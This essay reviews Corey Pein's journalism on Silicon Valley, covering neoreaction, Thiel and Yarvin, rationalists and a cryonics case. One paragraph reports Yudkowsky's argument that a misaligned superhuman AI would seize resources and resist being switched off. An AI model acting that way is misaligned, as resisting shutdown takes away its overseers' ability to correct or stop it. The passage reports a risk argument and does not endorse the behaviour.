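# Corey Pein on rationalists, the singularity and AI risk

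## Who Corey Pein is and whom he writes about

Corey Pein is an American investigative reporter who has written about the beliefs of Silicon Valley since 2014, usually to ridicule them. He reported for Willamette Week, a newspaper in Portland, Oregon, and later wrote a column for The Baffler, a small left-wing magazine that also carried his podcast, "News from Nowhere". His targets include people who would replace the president with a chief executive, pay a company to freeze their bodies after death, or await the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Some of these ideas circulate among people close to the rationalists, a community that formed around two blogs on better reasoning. Many rationalists worry about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills humanity or permanently deprives it of control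 over its future.

Pein came to the subject as a disappointed insider. In *Digital Doomlands*, a Portland Monthly interview, Dundas and Patail (2018) write that he grew up tinkering with code and then worked for two startups that failed. One was Demotix, a news photography service that he joined as editor-in-chief in 2012. Soon afterwards a larger picture agency bought Demotix, sent its war photographers to cover celebrities and planned to lay off half the staff. Pein told them that he had never failed in Silicon Valley, so he thought he should go there and try.

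Four of his texts matter here:

- May 2014: *Mouthbreathing Machiavellis Dream of a Silicon Reich*, an essay in The Baffler on the blogger Curtis Yarvin and the anti-democratic movement he inspired, neoreaction.
- March 2016: *Everybody Freeze!*, also in The Baffler, an attack on cryonics, the practice of preserving a dead person's body or head at very low temperature in the hope of later revival.
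- October 2017: *The Moldbug Variations*, a return to Yarvin in the same magazine after leaked emails put him back in the news.
- April 2018: *Live Work Work Work Die*, his first book, subtitled "A Journey into the Savage Heart of Silicon Valley".

### The book and how Pein made it

In 2015 Pein moved to San Francisco to pitch a technology startup to investors and to write about the attempt. He could not afford a lease, so he lived in short-term rentals. He shared a room in a flat he named the Hacker Condo, where the whole household had one key. In his Salon review (2018), Keith Spencer describes another house, where Pein paid $1,000 a month to a landlord who watched the tenants through surveillance cameras. Two people slept on cots in the living room, and a family of three shared a bedroom. Pein ended up in a backyard tent at $35 a night. He also tried gig work. Amazon's Mechanical Turk,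 a marketplace for tiny online tasks, rejected him, and according to The New Republic his advertisement on the freelancing site Fiverr drew four visits and no enquiries.

Pein's startup idea was called Laborize. A company such as Lyft would pay Laborize to organise a union among the drivers of its rival Uber. The drivers would strike for better pay, and Lyft would pick up the customers. Pein got a few laughs and one serious warning but raised no money, according to Truthdig's *Snooping Through Silicon Valley*. Mendick (2019), in *Work, work, work … until death?*, notes that nobody on the startup circuit discussed whether the scheme was moral.

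Pein's book has an introduction ("Billionaire or bust"), eight chapters and a conclusion. The early chapters include "Slums as a service", his phrase for the rentals he lived in, and one on gig work. The last two are "The aristocracy of brains" and "Onward, robot soldiers". The phrase "aristocracy of brains" comes from David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University and a promoter of eugenics, who told the class of 1907 that this was democracy's final purpose. About two-thirds of the way through, the book turns from memoir to history and politics, covering Stanford's eugenicists, neoreaction, and finally a conference on the singularity in the Netherlands, which Publishers Weekly (2018) treats as the climax. The part closest to the rationalists therefore depends less on what Pein lived through and more on what he read.

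Pein calls the book "not straightforward journalism, but truthful". Truthdig's reviewer enjoyed the prose but found the reporting unsettling, because Pein got much of his information from people who did not know he was interviewing them for a book, and he assumed that everything they said was on the record. People talk freely to a fellow founder, but these people had no chance to correct or explain their remarks.

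The same reviewer doubted the publisher's portrayal of Pein as an undercover operative, arguing that he plainly began by wanting to get rich. Pein has given some support to both versions. The book's provisional title was "How to Make $30 Billion the Silicon Valley Way", according to a Los Angeles Review of Books piece that Climateer Investing (2018) reposted in part. But in *The Moldbug Variations* Pein recalls telling people at The Baffler in 2014, the year before his move, about a possible book on the "dark politics" of Silicon Valley, so he was not simply someone who set out to get rich and later became disillusioned.

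A reader can learn quite a lot about conditions at the bottom of the industry from a book made this way. An eyewitness can establish that the landlord had cameras and that one pitching contest charged $29.70 to enter. Laborize also works as a crude experiment. Pein offered a probably illegal scheme to a roomful of people who supposedly wanted to improve the world, and their silence about its ethics is evidence about them, though not about the thousands he never met.

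The method is much weaker as evidence of how common an attitude is, because a satirist keeps the funniest encounters and drops the dull ones. It is weaker still on the people at the top. Pein interviewed no major founder or chief executive, and he is often guessing when he talks about their motives. When Dundas and Patail asked him what China could offer American technology companies, he answered that his "best guess" was freedom to experiment with gene editing and brain-machine interfaces, but he offered little to support it. Ridicule also can't settle whether a prediction is true, since a man who sounds absurd talking about superhuman machines at a conference may still be right that they will arrive.

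Reviewers mostly liked the book. Kirkus Reviews called it a "clearheaded reckoning" with the industry, but noted that Pein was not the first to spot a near-religious faith in technology there. A review in the Los Angeles Review of Books described it as brisk and entertaining, and as a sarcastic version of the bildungsroman, the novel of a young man's self-making. In Pein's version, the hero learns that such success stories miss the structural point. The historian Justin Tyler Clark, in a passage from the same magazine that e-flux excerpted, valued the insight that Silicon Valley fools itself first, since few of the hopefuls Pein met seemed aware that about 95 percent of startups fail.

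Nikil Saval made the sharpest complaint in a New York Times review, reprinted by Gulf News, where he wrote that the project had "an aura of laziness". Pein visited Google's headquarters, failed to get inside any building and fell back on facts other reporters had published, without citing them. Saval still thought the book caught something essential, because Pein starts in the industry's underbelly and never gets out, like many people who work there. Macmillan quotes that compliment on its page for the book but omits the preceding half-sentence about the author's "lackadaisical approach". The missing citations matter most in the last third of the book, where Pein makes large claims about ideas and influence that a reader would want to trace.

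### Rationalists, singularitarians and neoreactionaries

Pein's two essays on neoreaction never mention LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky or AI risk, so readers need to distinguish several groups before they can judge whether his criticism applies to the rationalists.

The rationalist community began in the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases that later became the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was a prominent contributor. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum for what its members called applied rationality, and his long series of posts, "The Sequences", became the community's foundational text. Sheon Han, a sympathetic but exasperated reader, recalls in *Rat Traps* that people there wrote treatises on decision theory and cartoon guides to theorems, and that everyone seemed very concerned about AI. Membership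 has no formal test, and Nate Soares, who led Yudkowsky's research institute for years, told Max Raskin in *Interview with Nate Soares* that belonging mostly depends on who your friends are.

Yudkowsky co-founded that institute in 2000, before the forum existed, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. He then came to believe that such an AI would probably destroy its makers, and the institute began working on how to prevent this. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

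In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity". Ray Kurzweil later popularized the idea. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes him as an inventor with dozens of patents, whose work ranges from synthesizers to devices for the blind. Because computing power has grown exponentially for decades, Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence and then far exceed it, while people merge with them and leave poverty and disease behind. A singularitarian is someone who expects a singularity and wants to bring it about or steer it.

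Yudkowsky also expects machines to outstrip people, but he thinks the result will be fatal unless someone first solves the hard technical problem of making a machine's goals match human welfare. Nobody knows how to do this, he argues, and a machine will pursue whatever goal its construction happened to give it. Greater intelligence would not fix a bad goal, because it would help the machine reach that goal without giving it a reason to adopt a kinder one. A machine far more capable than its makers would take the resources it needed, including those that people live on, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. He and Soares published a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025.

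Neoreaction is a doctrine about government. Yarvin, a San Francisco programmer, began blogging under the name Mencius Moldbug in 2007. He argues that America has too much democracy, and that universities, newspapers and parts of the state form an oppressive bloc, which he calls "the Cathedral". He proposes a national chief executive with the powers of a dictator. Many in the movement, also called the Dark Enlightenment, believe in inborn differences of intelligence between races. Its influence has spread well beyond blogs. In *Reactionary Bricolage*, Rosenberg (2026) describes Yarvin's thought as a mixture of anti-democratic social theory and a computational view of society, and notes his influence on powerful figures in the Trump administration.

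A critic who merges these groups as "believers in the singularity" and then says what such believers want will misrepresent either Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause their most powerful AI training for six months. Neither man signed it. Kurzweil found the letter's terms too vague and did not want to lose the benefits of AI in fields such as medicine. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that the letter asked for far too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Yarvin fits the label of singularity believer even less well, since his case for monarchy does not depend on machines becoming intelligent.

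Most rationalists do not seem to share Yarvin's politics either. Han cites a 2024 survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the rationalist writer Scott Alexander, in which 35 percent called themselves liberal, 30 percent social democratic and about 20 percent libertarian. The blog's readers are an imperfect sample of rationalists, though Han calls the survey the closest thing to a census.

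Still, a critic who groups these people can point to real connections. Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel all took part in the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in 2006, and Thiel funded both MIRI and Yarvin's software company. The groups also share readers. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander credits the early Moldbug with some "genuinely interesting speculations" about autocracy but accuses him of later betraying them. Han reports that some self-described rationalists take the neoreactionary philosopher Nick Land more seriously than he deserves, and that critics have therefore treated the blogs as a hidden route into neoreaction. Han himself blames open membership, which lets a group be judged by its worst followers, and says that the most discerning rationalists avoided Moldbug's doctrines.

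Later critics turned the grouping into a theory. The philosopher Émile Torres uses the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of beliefs that includes transhumanism, singularitarianism, rationalism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. R.U. Sirius, who interviewed Torres for *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, asked whether many people actually accept the whole bundle.

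## The essays on neoreaction and the rationalists' answer

Pein's first essay on neoreaction, published in The Baffler in May 2014, opens with a petition that Justine Tunney, a Google engineer and former Occupy Wall Street activist, had posted on the White House website two months earlier. The petition called for a referendum on retiring all government employees with full pensions, transferring administrative authority to the technology industry, and appointing Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, as chief executive of America. The press treated the petition as a joke, but Pein argued that Tunney was serious and had taken her proposals from Curtis Yarvin.

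He had good evidence for this. Tunney had told her Twitter followers to read Mencius Moldbug, Yarvin's pen name. The petition's first item repeated a phrase from a talk Yarvin gave to Californian technologists in 2012, in which he said Americans must "get over their dictator phobia" and called for a national chief executive. The audience applauded. Tunney has consistently refused the label "neoreactionary", according to *Neoreactionary movement*, a hostile article on the volunteer-run site RationalWiki. But Pein only needed to show that she had borrowed a slogan from Yarvin, which she could do without joining his movement.

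One engineer's petition would not matter much by itself. Pein conceded that neoreaction was still mostly an internet phenomenon, and Yarvin claimed only 500,000 views for his blog in November 2013. What worried Pein was who the readers were. Neoreactionaries, he wrote, were courting rich people in technology and did not need a mass following. He quoted the science fiction writer David Brin, who had told Yarvin in a blog comment that his posts were job applications to a future oligarchy. (Brin thought Yarvin would not get the job.)

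Pein then looked for signs that the courtship was working. In 2013 Balaji Srinivasan, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a speech on "exit" at a Silicon Valley "startup school". He wanted technologists to build "an opt-in society, ultimately outside the US, run by technology", and he named government, publishing and the universities as the enemy, calling them "the paper belt". Pein thought this mirrored Yarvin's "Cathedral" and concluded that the speech sold the authoritarian core of neoreaction without the bigotry, though he acknowledged that Srinivasan never mentioned Moldbug.

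Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, was the more prominent figure. He had invested in companies run by both Srinivasan and Yarvin, and he was the main backer of the Seasteading Institute, which hopes to build floating settlements outside national law. Yarvin's company, Tlon, made networking software. Its co-founder John Burnham had accepted $100,000 from Thiel in 2011, at 18, to skip college and work on asteroid mining, but ended up working with Yarvin instead. Pein enjoyed Yarvin's title at Tlon, "benevolent dictator for life", though this is an old joke among open-source programmers, who use it for the leaders of their projects.

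Pein explained why one investor could matter so much by pointing to the Koch brothers, industrialists who spent decades funding libertarian causes. He thought they had proved that serious money can put people with crazy ideas into positions of authority, and that much of the public eventually comes to accept those ideas. He added that the radicalism may intensify with each generation, so that today's libertarians "may be tomorrow's neo-reactionaries". The Koch comparison supports the general claim about money, but it doesn't show that anyone was spending money to put Yarvin's ideas into government, and Pein had no example of this in 2014. Thiel's investment in Tlon bought a share of a software company, and the political donations Pein mentioned went to Ted Cruz, a Republican senator.

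### Documented ties and resemblances

The investments and the words that Pein quoted are both documented. In a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible". In a 2012 lecture at Stanford, he said that a startup "is basically structured as a monarchy". A reader can find these remarks alarming without considering Yarvin.

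Pein went further and wrote that Thiel "echoed" Moldbug. His evidence is that the two men said similar things and that Yarvin had started blogging two years before the Cato essay. A common source in libertarianism would explain the similarity just as well. According to *Neoreactionary movement*, many neoreactionaries began as libertarians who decided that the free market could not survive democracy. Yarvin described his own path as "from Mises to Carlyle", from a free-market economist to a Victorian admirer of strong rulers. Thiel also made a libertarian complaint in his essay when he wrote that votes for women and the growth of welfare since 1920 had turned "capitalist democracy" into an oxymoron.

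Srinivasan's speech raises the same difficulty. "Exit" resembles one part of Yarvin's scheme, a patchwork of small corporate states that people can move between, but it is not much like Tunney's petition, which was about taking over the existing American government. Srinivasan said, while describing a similar wish of Google co-founder Larry Page, that people who liked their country could keep it. The phrase "exit from democratic society" is Pein's interpretation.

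Pein was careful to say that Thiel had never publicly endorsed neoreaction, and that the Stanford lecture did not recommend dictatorship for society at large. Soon afterwards he carelessly called it "clear" that Thiel sees corporations as the governments of the future and capitalists like himself as the kings. Between the two passages he offered only a couple more phrases from the Cato essay, one of them about "the unthinking demos". They show contempt for voters, which is bad enough, but nothing close to a plan for a monarchy.

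### The leaked emails

Thiel responded later in 2014, at a debate with the anthropologist David Graeber that The Baffler hosted in New York. When a New York Times reporter asked him about the essay, he called it "the full-on conspiracy theory", said he had found it vaguely flattering, and added that nobody was sitting around plotting the future. Pein reported this in "The Moldbug Variations", his 2017 essay for The Baffler, and wrote that Thiel "denied nothing". Thiel did deny a plot, but Pein had not alleged one. Pein had raised the question of whether Thiel shared Yarvin's views, and Thiel did not address it.

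A BuzzFeed investigation in October 2017 prompted the second essay. It drew on leaked emails among figures of the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that mixed white nationalism with internet mockery. In one exchange, Yarvin told Milo Yiannopoulos, a provocateur, that he had been "coaching Thiel". Yiannopoulos agreed that Thiel needed guidance on politics. "Less than you might think!" Yarvin replied. He said he had watched the election at Thiel's house, and that Thiel was "fully enlightened, just plays it very carefully".

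These emails are much better evidence than an echo, because in them one of the two men describes the relationship. Pein still detected "a bit of boastfulness" in them, and doubted that Thiel turned to Yarvin for tactical advice as Donald Trump did to his adviser Steve Bannon. He admitted that it was unclear when the exchange took place and which election it referred to. But he felt sure that Yarvin was "a valued voice in Thiel's circle of friends".

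Pein had a small piece of evidence of his own. After the 2014 debate, Yarvin emailed to congratulate him on a book deal that Pein had not yet signed. Someone at The Baffler who knew about the book had told Thiel, and Pein guessed, reasonably, that Thiel had told Yarvin.

In the essay, Pein read too much into Yarvin's description of Thiel as "fully enlightened". He asked what the words could mean coming from a founder of the Dark Enlightenment, and answered by listing Yarvin's beliefs, including absolute rulers for corporate fiefdoms, inborn racial differences in intelligence, and the idea that Nazi Germany had acted in self-defence. But the phrase comes from a message that Pein himself thought boastful, and nothing in it shows which of these beliefs Thiel held. Thiel might have agreed with Yarvin about democracy and rejected the rest. By the end, Pein wrote that Thiel "presumably" saw Trump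 as a vehicle for his enlightened vision. He also wished, without much hope, that federal inspectors would review the beliefs of Thiel, whose data company, Palantir, worked for the CIA and the Pentagon.

### The book chapter and the argument in 2022

Pein's book came out six months later. Its chapter "The aristocracy of brains" discusses the neoreactionaries alongside Stanford's early eugenicists. The obvious link is a belief that intelligence is inherited and that the intelligent should rule. Both essays had already attacked "human biodiversity", the neoreactionary term for supposed racial differences in intelligence, which Pein called "racism in a lab coat".

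Reviewers seem to have paid more attention to the squalid housing than to this chapter, which deserved a closer look. e-flux introduced Clark's review by mentioning the "strange and troubling ideologies" Pein uncovers among the industry's leaders, but then chose an excerpt about lodgings and pitching contests. A century separates Stanford's David Starr Jordan from Yarvin, and two people can hold the same ugly belief without one having learned it from the other. A historian would want to see who read whom, and Saval's complaint about missing citations suggests that the book makes this hard to check.

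Later events have supported Pein's argument about money better than his argument about echoes. In 2022 two Republican candidates for the Senate, Blake Masters in Arizona and J.D. Vance in Ohio, spoke favourably of Yarvin's plan to "retire all government employees", the slogan from Tunney's petition. Thiel had backed each with $15 million, according to The Nation's *The Reactionary Prophet of Silicon Valley*, whose author, as an editor at The Baffler, had helped publish Pein's 2014 essay. Masters lost, but Vance won and became vice president in January 2025.

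This is close to what Pein feared when he invoked the Kochs, and predicting it in 2014 took some nerve. It still does not prove that Thiel paid for Yarvin's doctrine. A donor can back a candidate for many reasons, and some politicians wanted a smaller civil service long before Moldbug. But The American Spectator's 2014 claim that neoreaction was too silly to matter looks much worse today than Pein's alarm does.

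Pein told The Nation that it depressed him to see "one rich man's favor" raise such writing so high, and that Yarvin's rise was an argument for confiscating the wealth of all billionaires. He also criticized the idea of the Cathedral directly, which he had seldom done before. He asked why universities, newspapers and the federal bureaucracy, if they were so powerful, were still debating whether to charge Trump over the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. He blamed the weakness of those institutions and "the dominance of capital". The objection is fair, but Yarvin could answer that his Cathedral has no central administrator, and that a bloc that shapes respectable opinion might still be slow to prosecute a former president.

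### How the rationalists came into it

Neither of Pein's essays mentions the rationalists. He came closest in 2014, when he joked that the new ideology contained "some Ray Kurzweil for color" and listed "transhumanist libertarians" among Yarvin's readers. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.) Other writers connected neoreaction to the rationalists, and they had some basis for doing so.

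Yarvin commented often on Overcoming Bias when Yudkowsky wrote there. Michael Anissimov worked for Yudkowsky's institute and later ran a neoreactionary blog called More Right, whose title plays on LessWrong. *Neoreactionary movement* claims that for a long time people encountered these ideas only on LessWrong, unless they stumbled on a neoreactionary blog.

In November 2012 a LessWrong user asked why Moldbug was so popular on the site. Some users answered that the forum likes contrarians and people who build big systems in long blog posts. One credited Moldbug with showing that a political philosophy could do without democracy. Others found him long-winded, careless about American history or plainly wrong about climate change, and several doubted that he was popular at all. In a later discussion, *nrx vs prog assumptions locating the sources of disagreement*, users traced LessWrong's connection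 to neoreaction to Yarvin's comments on Overcoming Bias and to Anissimov. One recalled that "several active NR posters" had decided LessWrong was not for them and that some had moved to More Right.

Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic of both camps, made a fuller case in 2016 while raising money for *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book about Yudkowsky, Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land. In *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, published by Eruditorum Press, she pointed to Thiel's funding of both camps and cited former participants who remembered a vocal neoreactionary faction on LessWrong and a larger group willing to take it seriously. Yet she stated without reservation that Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary and has been actively hostile to the movement's worst beliefs. Because Sandifer thinks Yudkowsky is a crackpot who leads something like a cult, her word on this carries more weight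 than a friend's would.

### The rationalists' answer

No prominent rationalist seems to have answered Pein by name. This is not very surprising, since he had not accused them of anything, and their main replies to the charge of neoreaction either came before his first essay or addressed other critics.

In March 2013, Scott Alexander published a long, sympathetic summary of neoreactionary thought. On 20 October, seven months before Pein wrote about Tunney, he followed it with "The Anti-Reactionary FAQ", in which he went through the movement's claims and argued that many of them were false. Sandifer complained on Eruditorum Press that Alexander got bogged down in tiny details in the FAQ and never reached the big picture, which made the earlier summary the better essay.

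That is partly true, but Yarvin is weakest on details. Pein said in 2014 that Yarvin "needs answering" and then mostly quoted and mocked him, which works on readers who already find dictatorship repellent. An engineer who half believes that kings governed better than parliaments needs someone to check the history, though neither approach does anything about Thiel's money.

According to *Neoreactionary movement*, Yudkowsky explicitly repudiated neoreaction and cited Alexander's FAQ. In 2016 he still insisted that he wanted nothing to do with its followers. Asked why Moldbug was so popular on LessWrong, Yudkowsky replied, "He's not," and that answer is now in the thread's title. As evidence, he cited the site's 2012 survey, in which 30 of 1,195 respondents, or 2.5 percent, called themselves reactionary or "Moldbuggian".

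Later surveys give similar or lower figures:

| Year | Respondents choosing "reactionary" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 40 | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 3 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 6 | 1.2% |

In *2022 Survey Results*, liberals and libertarians together accounted for about three-fifths of the answers. So the typical LessWrong user was not a neoreactionary in any year for which there are figures.

The exact percentages deserve little weight, though, because the respondents were volunteers and the wording of a question can change the result. When Alexander's survey of his own readers changed its example of neoreaction from Singapore to the writings of Curtis Yarvin, the number who chose neoreaction fell by more than half. People can also sympathize with parts of neoreaction without choosing the label. The 2013 LessWrong survey asked people to rate "human biodiversity" from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.7, with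 at least a quarter choosing 4 or 5. Some may have read the phrase innocently, but openness to one of neoreaction's central claims was clearly more common than choosing the label.

Even 2.5 percent is probably more than a survey of the general public would find. Yudkowsky allowed for this and attributed any excess to the readers Yarvin had brought with him to Overcoming Bias. He therefore accepted that rationalists and neoreactionaries had shared a forum, but denied that they shared beliefs.

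Alexander's later writing shows what a rationalist could like in Yarvin's early blog. In "Moldbug Sold Out", the 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, he recalls reading the blog in 2013 and disagreeing with it, but thinking some parts were good. He argues that the early Yarvin regarded populist dictatorship as a disaster and designed safeguards against it. The ruler would be someone who had never sought election. A board of directors could dismiss him and use cryptographic keys to disable the weapons of troops who stayed loyal to him. Small city-states would compete for residents. Alexander draws up sixteen tests from the old posts and finds that the Trump administration, which Yarvin now supports, passes none.

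He also attacks Yarvin's favourite comparison of a monarchy to a well-run company. A company can safely give its chief executive great power because the state enforces the company's rules and stops him from stealing the profits. A national chief executive has no such authority above him. The same objection applies to extending Thiel's remark about startups to whole countries, and it is a better argument against doing so than any in Pein's essays.

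Alexander and Pein disagree about when Yarvin went wrong. Alexander places the betrayal in the late 2010s, once power was within reach. Pein had already described Yarvin in 2014 as looking for patrons, and the 2012 talk and Thiel's investment fit that account. But on his early blog Yarvin told followers to avoid all political activism, which is odd advice from someone seeking a powerful patron. Alexander and Pein also differ over the alt-right. Pein called neoreaction a subset of it, while Alexander, in *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, calls the two movements "philosophically and culturally incompatible" and says that the alt-right simply won. He grants that some neoreactionaries switched sides, and Yarvin's friendly emails to Yiannopoulos suggest that neoreaction's founder was at least on good terms with the alt-right.

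In February 2021, the New York Times revived the old association between rationalists and neoreaction in a long article on Alexander's blog and the rationalists. Aaronson (2021), a computer scientist sympathetic to the community, took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. In *A grand anticlimax*, he called this entirely correct in one sense, because if you teach people to think for themselves, some of them will think bad things. He judged the benefit worth the risk. That is a good defence of open argument in general, but it doesn't answer Sandifer's complaint that neoreactionaries had gathered on LessWrong in unusual numbers.

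Thiel's money is harder to dismiss, but sharing an investor is weak evidence of sharing a creed, particularly when Yudkowsky has repudiated neoreaction and Yarvin has written against Yudkowsky. *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the Times affair, argues that the rationalists are not representative of Silicon Valley and have far less influence there than the newspaper implied, which would make them a poor guide to what the industry thinks. If so, Pein lost little by leaving them out of his essays on neoreaction, where Thiel was the person with the money and the political connections.

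## Cryonics and the singularity as a false promise

More rationalists support cryonics than support monarchy, and Pein's attack on cryonics is more concrete than his essays on Yarvin. "Everybody Freeze!" is mainly about the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a non-profit in Scottsdale, Arizona. It begins with Kim Suozzi, who died of brain cancer in January 2013, at 23. Alcor removed her head and preserved it in the hope that someone would revive her mind. The New York Times put her story on its front page in 2015, and Pein thought the newspaper had been gullible about a "botched mortuary procedure conducted by a gang of creepy scam artists".

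That phrase contains two accusations, that the preservation failed and that Alcor was cheating its customers. Each needs its own evidence, because neither implies the other.

### The preservation of Kim Suozzi

After a customer's legal death, a cryonics team cools the body and replaces the blood with a cryoprotectant, a kind of medical antifreeze. If enough of it reaches the brain, the tissue should vitrify, meaning it hardens like glass without forming ice crystals. The tissue is then stored in liquid nitrogen at −196°C, where it barely changes, in the hope that future technology can repair it.

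Pein took his facts from *Cryopreservation of Kim Suozzi* (2014), an article in Alcor's own magazine that gives an almost minute-by-minute timeline of what went wrong. The temperature logger had dead batteries. The chest-compression machine stopped, and someone had to do compressions by hand for five minutes. A cooling device was missing from the ice bath. The staff disagreed about the right temperature for surgery, and at 9:51 the severed head fell out of its holding ring. In his retelling, Pein supplied mock translations of the jargon ("Her head fell out") and then quoted Alcor's verdict that the success of the perfusion, the pumping of fluid through her blood vessels, "appears negligible". The biologist PZ Myers reprinted the retelling on the blog Pharyngula, in *Extropians, Kurzweil, Libertarians, and the deluded immortality scam*.

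Pein mostly read the report correctly, but he wrote that a thermometer in Suozzi's nose had supplied the only data from the procedure. Alcor had said this only about the first stage, before surgery. More importantly, the passage that Myers reprinted starts when Alcor takes custody of the body, so it includes the dead batteries but omits the delay of about an hour before that. Suozzi stopped breathing at about 5:55 in the morning, but the hospice nurse who had to pronounce her dead arrived at 6:59, and Alcor could not legally take charge of the body before then. Alcor judged that the most damaging event in the case was the hospice's decision to discharge her shortly before she died, which left her family waiting for a nurse.

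Alcor later withdrew the verdict that Pein quoted. According to Alcor's *Corrigendum (correction) for Case A-2643*, the staff had relied on uncalibrated scans and on a rule of thumb that a well-protected brain loses water and shrinks away from the skull, and Suozzi's brain had hardly shrunk. When Alcor calibrated the scans in October 2015, about half of the brain, excluding the tumour and the fluid-filled cavities, appeared to have reached roughly the concentration needed for vitrification. The rest had frozen with partial protection. The cooling record fitted this reading, since neither of the two probes recorded the kink in the temperature curve that the heat given off by freezing water would have caused. Alcor now presumes that the hour without circulation opened the blood-brain barrier, and that this kept the brain from shrinking.

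The calibration took place five months before Pein's essay came out, but the correction is undated, so he may not have been able to read it. The correction doesn't make the procedure a success, because by Alcor's corrected figures about half of the brain still froze. The brain had already gone an hour without oxygen, and the patient's tumour had been damaging it.

Even a perfect result would have meant only that very little ice had formed. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* explains that no complex organism has ever gone through the full protocol and come back to life. Single cells can survive freezing and thawing, but a kidney treated the same way fails. In *Frozen love*, a version of the Times story, Amy Harmon told readers that nobody could know which fragments of Suozzi's identity might survive, "if any". Pein leaves out that doubt when he describes the coverage as an inspirational saga.

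### The charge of fraud

Pein explained the alleged con partly by the politics of the people running it. He called Alcor's leaders "Ayn Rand–worshiping", a reference to the novelist who treated selfishness as a virtue, and traced their history to the beginnings of modern transhumanism. Alcor's head at the time was Max More, formerly Max O'Connor. *Cryonics Taken Apart*, an admiring summary of Pein's essay in Biopolitical Times, recounts that More had co-founded a British cryonics group in 1986 and later created the Extropy Institute.

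The extropians were futurists, many of them in California, who wanted to abolish governments and advance every technology as fast as possible. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, listed freezing bodies among their enthusiasms, along with nanotechnology and genetic modification. So Pein was right that cryonics and libertarian politics had developed together. A LessWrong post, *a double feature on the extropians*, names Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson as prominent members of the same online group in the 1990s. This links the extropians to the rationalists, though Pein does not seem to have made that connection himself.

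None of this shows that anyone at Alcor was lying. More's career suggests that he sincerely believed in cryonics, since he helped found a cryonics group in 1986 and was still in the field thirty years later.

Perry Metzger argued in the comments under Myers's post that the people at Alcor were sincere. He was not neutral, having founded the extropians' mailing list, according to *Diminishing degrees of separation*, a message by a later member who searched the list's archives. CryptoCoinsNews also quotes him describing himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist". But his argument does not depend on who he is. A scam, he wrote, requires people who deceive others on purpose to enrich themselves. He argued that nearly everyone at Alcor could earn more elsewhere, even at Starbucks, and that few con artists "publish complete accounts of their work, including all mistakes".

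Metzger gave no salary figures, so his point about pay rests on his word. His point about publication is much stronger, because Pein could not have written his account of the operating room without Alcor's report. In *Writing Case Reports*, an article adapted from Alcor's procedures manual, Aschwin de Wolf gives transparency towards members and the public as a main reason for writing such reports. But Alcor was slower to be frank in this case than Metzger implied. In its first announcement, which a LessWrong user quoted in *[LINK] The Cryopreservation of Kim Suozzi*, Alcor said that stabilisation, transport, surgery and perfusion "all went smoothly". The report that described the dead batteries came out fourteen months after Suozzi's death.

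Myers also wrote that Suozzi had signed over her life insurance to Alcor, which angered several of his readers. Alcor's *Cryonics* (2014), the magazine issue that carried the report, says she made her arrangements after a successful fundraising campaign. Alcor still received the money, but if it came from donors, the story that Alcor stripped a dying woman of her assets needs correcting.

Some of Myers's readers answered that intent did not matter. One compared cryonics to selling crystals to cancer patients, which is wrong whatever the seller believes. David Gerard, a critic of cryonics who writes for RationalWiki, granted that cryonicists are "painfully sincere" but asked when, after forty years, such clever people should have known better. Metzger wrongly told another reader that recklessness requires intent. A commenter who had sat on a murder jury pointed out that a reckless person disregards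 an obvious risk and need not want anyone harmed.

Pein's evidence supports this lesser charge much better than a charge of fraud. An organisation that had been preserving bodies for four decades concluded from the Suozzi case that it should test its batteries and use a checklist. If a hospital reported the same thing after an operation, people would call it negligent, and its honesty about the errors would not be much of a defence.

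Metzger also argued that cryonics cannot shorten a life, because the work begins only after death. Alcor's report makes that less certain. Suozzi chose to stop eating and drinking, and the hospice's medical director thought she might otherwise live for quite a while. The report does not give her reason, but she and her boyfriend had already decided that, if treatment failed, they would protect her brain from the tumour as far as possible. A hope of revival may well have affected when she died. That would not make Alcor dishonest, but it would mean that, if Alcor is wrong about revival, the mistake could shorten a patient's life.

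Metzger claimed very little about whether cryonics works. Chemical reactions that take seconds at room temperature would take tens of thousands of years in liquid nitrogen, which leaves plenty of time for someone to invent a repair. He said nobody knows whether a preserved brain still contains enough information to reconstruct a person. One reader responded by offering to sell him Prague Castle, on the grounds that future politicians *may* legalise the transfer. There is a real objection in the joke, because a seller who promises only a possibility can never be proved wrong. Metzger could reply that cryonics, unlike the castle offer, has some evidence behind it, since electron microscopes show most of the wiring between neurons still in place after preservation. But preserved wiring is still far from a living mind, and he did not claim otherwise, so he answered the charge of fraud well but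 left the charge of failure mostly unanswered.

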